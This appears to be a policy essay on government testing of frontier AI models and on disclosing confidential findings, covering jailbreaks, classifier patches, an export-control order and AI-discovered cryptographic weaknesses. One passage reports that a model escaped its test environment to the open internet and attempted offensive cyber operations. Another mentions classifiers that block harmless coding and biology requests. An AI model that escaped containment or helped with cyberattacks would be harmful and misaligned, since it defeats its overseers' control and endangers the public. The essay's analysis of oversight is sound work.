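Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download, is a similar case. CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities in July 2026, so the American pause on public reports evidently had exceptions. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to Khanna's letter, an outside researcher reported in August that the model had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The governments had tested something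 else and worked fast, but outsiders still learned something important about the model that the official assessment did not report.

### Skill, and what developers fixed

In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The testers needed to know both ordinary computer security and how to manipulate AI agents to turn the flaws into a working attack, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. This is the clearest documented case of a confidential finding by US government testers that changed a product, though CAISI made the attack work on a version already on sale.

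UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports that year. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained parts of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the complete system had become substantially stronger.

Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one attack, patched weaknesses that British and American testers had found in its classifiers, and made the classifiers better at recognising disguised requests. When it published its account in September 2025, it was still improving its defences using another universal jailbreak that the testers had recently developed with an automated system.

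These cases show that government testers can find faults that a well-funded company has missed. To judge how safe the model is, testers also need to estimate how many faults remain, which they could do if two teams worked independently. Suppose the company found 20 faults and a government found 12, with 8 on both lists. The government would have found 8 of the company's 20, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all faults, there would be 30 in total (12 ÷ 0.4). The two teams together found 24, so about six would remain.

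The overlap between two teams' lists of faults can be used to estimate how many faults both missed, but only if neither team has seen the other's list. Anthropic gave the government testers its list of known vulnerabilities, which saved them time but would make the estimate unreliable. Some faults are also much harder to find than others, so the true number remaining would probably be higher than the estimate.

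### Independence

The American center has only modest formal independence, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. It reports directly to the director of NIST, who is now also the center's acting director, so nobody between the center's staff and the head of NIST has the job of defending an unpopular result.

Critics of the center's informal reporting line to a White House office fear that the center could soften its findings and that politics could influence decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. Others expect the arrangement to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

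Both sides could be right, because a center that the White House listens to might have more influence on what happens to a model but less freedom to say that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Readers could normally look for signs of this by comparing the center's reports from before and after the change, but there are hardly any recent ones.

The center also depends on the companies it tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with dedicated teams and technical staff to work with the evaluators. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Such support would help with the shortages of money and skill, and companies have an honest interest in a competent tester. But public money would be a better solution, because a center that runs its tests on a developer's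 computers, alongside the developer's engineers, may find it harder to reach a conclusion the developer dislikes.

UK AISI publishes more and has more money, but it can't be sure of getting the next model. Kelly, reporting on the new models of late September, wrote that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The White House's request may explain both cases, but an institute that can't be sure of access still has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests.

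### The June 2026 export-control order

The American government's testers, who work within the Commerce Department, can't order a company to do anything, but another part of the department gave a company an order in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Officials first tried to get the company to pause the release, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On the evening of 12 June, they sent a letter that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

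Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy of a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models. The letter invoked a power under a 2018 export law that, according to one expert, the Commerce Department had never used. Other specialists doubted that the law applied, since customers use these models remotely and nobody exports them.

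Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. In this case the government was withholding information from the developer as well as the public. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though they had presumably not seen the government's evidence either.

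The public learned more on 30 June, when Anthropic wrote that the order had followed the report by Amazon's researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

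In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He neither confirmed nor denied a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, which he said the law did not require.

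Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with other accounts of CAISI's view. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its assessment was an odd reason to take the model off the market. However, both of these accounts come from Anthropic's side, and CAISI may have formed its view of the safeguards after the order.

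Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later. Lutnick credited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that he also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Users soon complained that the restored Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

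The order shows that the US government will act forcefully on information it doesn't publish. It is much weaker evidence that special access helped officials understand the model better. The only trigger anyone has identified came from a private company and involved a technique that Anthropic described as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. An ordinary customer could have tried that after 9 June. The government may also have had secret intelligence about foreign spies' plans for the models, which would make the order more reasonable, but nobody outside the government can assess that.

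Politics might have played a part too. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the administration also restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, so hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even with the same facts, the two sides could have disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, because neither industry nor government had an agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, since it apparently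 needed little more than a simple request. An official who cared most about ease of use could therefore judge its severity differently from Anthropic.

The order also made the testing less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in Executive Order 14409. These tools are crude. An export control restricts foreigners' access, whereas the AI Office can order a provider to reduce a particular risk.

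### Whether a government test has stopped a release

Nobody has publicly documented a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what a government test found. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan was for 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

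OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. In between, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government therefore delayed the general release to gain time for testing. It had asked for the limits before these tests, and no one has said that a particular result kept them in force.

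The tests may still have changed the product. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after going back and forth with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). However, he had good reason to praise the government, and Axios does not report what the changes were.

OpenAI's talks with officials might have led it to make its cyber safeguards more conservative. In its July system card, the company lists a more conservative approach to these safeguards among the most important points, and reports that they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The main points of the June preview card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, don't seem to include this approach. But OpenAI's comparison is with earlier models, not with the preview, and it presents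 the approach as its usual practice of starting cautiously.

The lack of a documented delay is hard to interpret because several explanations would leave much the same published record. Government tests may never have found anything serious enough to justify a delay. They may have found serious problems that developers fixed before the planned release date. Or a developer may have postponed a model without ever having announced its release date, so outsiders would not have noticed the delay.

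Officials also have a reason to deny that they influence releases. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so the White House said after the GPT-5.6 talks that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Officials would probably have said the same thing even if they did have a veto.

Suppose the public had a one in five chance of learning about each delay that a government test caused. After three delays, there would still be a 51 percent chance that the public had heard of none (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The public would therefore be only about twice as likely to hear of no delays if none had happened as if three had.

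For the most prominent models, the chance of a leak is probably much higher than one in five. The press reported the request to OpenAI on the day Altman told his staff about it, and Anthropic announced the export-control order within hours. A long delay to a flagship model involves hundreds of employees and impatient customers. A government test is therefore fairly unlikely to have secretly held one back for months. A delay of a week, a weaker version of a model or a cancelled minor product would be much easier to hide.

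Developers also delay models on their own initiative. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision, and it probably was, but the announcement could have read the same if a confidential government finding had contributed.

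## Whether the confidential record should be made public

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic announced its delay, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them of weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects bank transfers, messages and most web traffic. The agencies did not say which parts were affected.

### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

The White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the announcement. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", *Feds* reports (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In a separate notice the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture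 Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies did not explain how the two descriptions fit together, but both could be true, since a flaw may endanger secrets that have to last for decades without letting anyone empty a bank account today.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained a little more in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exact timelines.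 They are also strengthening safeguards so their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that they had been discussing this with the administration since the summer. They did not name an algorithm. The best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings is probably that both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

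Anthropic has published other findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company published results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, and outside experts judged the new attack far from practical. Anthropic seems to publish a finding when it threatens nothing in use and to hold it back when it does. That rule is sensible, but it means the published findings are mostly harmless, so the public record will tend to look reassuring.

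Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, calls careful disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten deployed systems and people need time to assess and fix the problem (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she distinguishes this caution from slowing discovery itself. Modern cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

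Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement. They did not mention a pause in their own research, but *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that both companies and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The story relies on two unnamed people, who also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant code-breaking findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules. If the account is right, secrecy about findings has already turned into limits on the research itself, which is the step Goldwasser warned against.

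On a podcast, Sam Altman defended the government's role, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. That seems right, so the reasons for hiding a flaw in the world's encryption do little to justify withholding a model's score on a biology test.

### What each reason for secrecy covers

People give at least five reasons for keeping the record confidential. Each applies much better to some of the four kinds of material than to others.

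| Reason | Access to the model | Developer's documents | Government's findings | Standard of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details could help attackers | Rarely | Safeguard designs, unfixed flaws | Working attacks, dangerous instructions | Rarely |
| Trade secrets | Features of unreleased models | Yes | Only where they reveal a design | No |
| Developers would share less | Where access is voluntary | Unless the law requires them | Especially unflattering ones | No |
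| Models could train on published tests | No | Test questions only | Questions and solutions, not scores | Questions, not the passing score |
| Classified methods | Rarely | Rarely | Results that expose a secret technique | Yes |

The risk of helping attackers is the best of these reasons for confidentiality, and it was greater for the cryptography findings than for most flaws in AI products. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day, but a mathematical weakness in encryption can't be patched, so every organisation that relies on that encryption has to replace it. Even so, this risk rarely justifies hiding that a test took place. UK AISI could have published how long it tested o1's knowledge of biology, and with what kind of access, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

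There are exceptions, because sometimes just knowing that a result exists is useful. A rival that learns someone has found a weakness in common encryption has a reason to spend computing power looking for it. Lara Thurnherr of King's College London similarly worries that leaked test results could point competitors or criminals towards research they would not have thought promising. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is about what the two institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries, but the danger is greater when the public is told. The agencies accepted some of this risk on 2 December when they announced that the discoveries existed, presumably because they needed people to hurry.

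Critics reply that the secret won't last. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, secrecy might give defenders a few months to replace vulnerable systems, but defenders who don't know which algorithm is weak may replace the wrong ones first.

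The case for protecting trade secrets is strong for a model's architecture or training data, which Thurnherr would by default withhold even from allied institutes, but much weaker for findings. A government can report that a jailbreak worked half the time without describing the classifier it defeated, and a result isn't a trade secret just because it embarrasses the company. The need for protection also falls over time. Thurnherr places pre-deployment results among the most sensitive material until the model is released, then moves them to a middle category that is decided case by case.

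Of the reasons to keep the record confidential, the fear that developers would share less applies to the most material and depends most on the law. Thurnherr warns that companies might withhold information from an institute that can't compel them to share it, especially one that doesn't know what to ask for. Thurnherr adds that keeping companies cooperative would matter less if the institutes gained powers to compel them. The EU's AI Office already has such powers, but a legal order can't easily produce the close help that OpenAI's engineers gave UK AISI in 2025.

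The closest thing to evidence for this fear is that UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 soon after its report on Mythos 5, though the White House may have been the reason. By November, Anthropic's system card included the institute's tests again. The highly critical report apparently did no lasting damage to the institute's access, although the two sides may have had difficult conversations that nobody has described.

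If test questions are published, models may be trained on them and score higher without becoming more capable. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions unaided and has memorised the published answers to a random 30 of the 100. It will also get about 18 of the other 60 right, raising its score to about 58. This justifies keeping live questions private, but not hiding the score, the number of questions or the subjects. A tester can also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that others can check whether they were any good.

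Classification protects government secrets. Publishing a test built around a hacking technique the NSA uses would reveal the technique, and publishing a threshold might let a developer tune a model to score just below it. The government can address both concerns without concealing the rules of its voluntary framework, which the president's order did not classify. The NSA made a similar separation in December, when it published guidance on which encryption methods to find and remove but kept the underlying discoveries secret. However, a cryptographer soon used the guidance to guess what the discoveries were.

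### The case for publication

Comparing the published lattice results with the unpublished weaknesses gives the clearest evidence that outsiders are useful. Experts could read the lattice papers, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained the results on the day Anthropic released them. Against current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group expected the attack to improve and recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support. Three days later, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

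The public had only guesses about the secret findings, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected them. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds used on the web, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", in the looser sense cryptographers use. Nobody with official knowledge confirmed these claims.

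*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value that week. Soghoian worried more about hasty upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official reassuring the public that "people don't need to hoard food". Some of the panic had other causes, including rumours about AI and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Still, if Schneier's source was right, the secrecy failed to hide the affected algorithm from attackers and left everyone else without a reliable account of the danger.

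Whether a few experts are enough to catch mistakes, as those who favour secrecy can argue, depends on the finding. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A modest improvement on an existing attack is much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may prove the wrong thing if the theorem is stated badly, and it often takes human experts to notice. Most tests of AI models are more like the modest improvement, because no single run can show that a virology score was meaningful or that the testers tried hard enough.

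Secrecy can also hide a poor test, because when an agency publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a week's work by two people from three months' work by a large team. Political pressure is equally hard to see. The NSA has a further conflict because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. Soghoian told Reuters that you never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". He raised the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, though there is no public evidence that it did. In 2014, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said the agency had known for years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, but the NSA denied it.

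The US government has a procedure for weighing such secrets against public safety, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

However, testers who expect a published report to make headlines may soften their findings, and a company may contest every sentence of a public report that it would have accepted in private. UK AISI's frank account of the Mythos 5 accident is evidence that publication does not generally have these effects.

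The last argument for publication is that without it, the public can't tell whether a government acted on what it knew. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name the models or give dates or reasons. If the article is right, government testing has affected releases more than published documents show, which would be evidence against the sceptics' view that officials learn little. But outsiders can't check whether the decisions were sound or whether the government treated competing companies alike.

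Naming a rejected model could expose a company's plans or reveal something about the threshold. Annual totals would be much safer. The government could publish how many models it had assessed and how many it had asked developers to change, delay or withhold. California and New York are already due to publish or report anonymised totals for safety incidents. Totals for government decisions would be more informative because they are unlikely to all be zero.

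### Publishing part of the record

Most of these arguments are compatible with partial disclosure. The easiest step would be to publish a list of government tests. For each model, it would give the agency, the dates of access, the subjects covered and whether the testers had versions with safeguards removed. NIST gave only a total in May 2026. An outsider could use the list to verify that a particular model had a government test before release, see how long the testers had, and check whether the developer's system card omitted the test. The list would also have shown what UK AISI had been able to do with the models released in late September.

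A list does not show the quality of a test or its result. To protect unreleased products, an agency could add each model on its release date and add cancelled models after a fixed period. The agency should also list every routine subject, including those where it found nothing, because an entry that appeared only when it found a problem would reveal the finding.

Governments could go further and publish their reports with marked and justified redactions. UK AISI partly did this in the 2024 joint reports when it acknowledged its unpublished biology findings, but it did not explain why it withheld them. California's rules for developers are a better model because a company must describe and justify what it removes. A government report could also state roughly how long each missing passage is and whether it would change the report's conclusions. Outsiders could then check where the gaps are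 and whether the stated reasons fit the subject, though not whether those reasons are honest. For example, "trade secret" would be a strange reason to remove a refusal rate.

Delayed publication suits information that becomes safe to release over time. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, so the public got the papers and an expert assessment together. Once documents are published, outsiders can check everything in them, although too late to influence the original decision. Weaknesses in safeguards could be published after they are fixed. It is harder to decide when to publish the cryptography weaknesses, because many organisations will switch encryption methods long after Anthropic and OpenAI do, and someone who has stored encrypted messages may be able to read them even after the switch. Detailed instructions for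 a biological weapon may never become safe to publish. A fixed date for review would still help, if officials had to give a reason each time they extended the delay.

A delay also gives someone time to quietly change the document before it comes out. Cryptographers guard against this with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. But anyone can hash a guess and compare, so a hash is a poor way to hide a text that can be guessed, as the lattice episode showed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the secret paper's title, which would let him later prove that he had known it. Another user had AI models produce plausible titles until one matched.

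Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before computing the hash. With 128 random bits, a guesser who already knew the exact title would still face about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An agency could publish such a hash of its full report on the day a model is released, and reveal the report and the random string years later. Outsiders could then verify that officials had written exactly that text by the model's release date, but not that it was accurate. The hash would be useless if the agency never released the report.

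When secrets can't safely be published for years, reviewers with clearance need to read everything. METR has played a similar role with Anthropic's risk reports, and it could publish its judgement. By contrast, the cryptographers who know about the December weaknesses are, by Soghoian's account, sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. They may have helped the government a great deal, but they could tell the public almost nothing. Reviewers should at least be free to say publicly whether the secret material supports the official conclusion and whether the agency gave them everything they asked for. Outsiders still couldn't verify the conclusion themselves, but they would know whether independent reviewers agreed with it, and they could check the reviewers' judgement after a delayed release.

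Finding the reviewers would take work. Rosen and O'Brien include a proposal for a reserve of experts who already have clearance and can help in an emergency. In the same set of responses, Theo Bearman suggests standards for model access that would let qualified outside groups run their own tests, partly because the government may not keep up with the number of new models. A clearance requirement would exclude many good candidates. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from other countries might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

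In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommends outside review of the classified US benchmark. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centers to assess the standards the NSA uses to judge models. Candidates include MITRE's national security center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to approve it. The review would take extra time and money, but the centers already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings.

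The centers would be less independent of the government than of AI developers. They depend on federal sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that chose the assessor would also be responsible for the agency being assessed. Congress or an inspector general might be a better choice. Under Liu's plan, NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, so an outsider could check whether a known partner met them, but the public could not check the benchmark. The assessor could help by publishing even one unclassified page stating whether the tests measure what the NSA thinks they measure.

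Governments can also check one another. Thurnherr thinks the American and British institutes should by default share with other countries' institutes their standards for testing and managing risk, testing software and definitions of an incident. The two institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and the results for released models. They should keep the most sensitive material, such as early access to models and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, out of the network, though close allies might still exchange it.

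The US government has since classified its cyber threshold, the part of the record closest to what Thurnherr would share first. If the US shared its standard with UK AISI, and UK AISI had tested the same model, it could notice a mistake that nobody inside the US government had reason to look for. The public still could not verify anything directly, but UK AISI is more likely than the American center to publish what it found.
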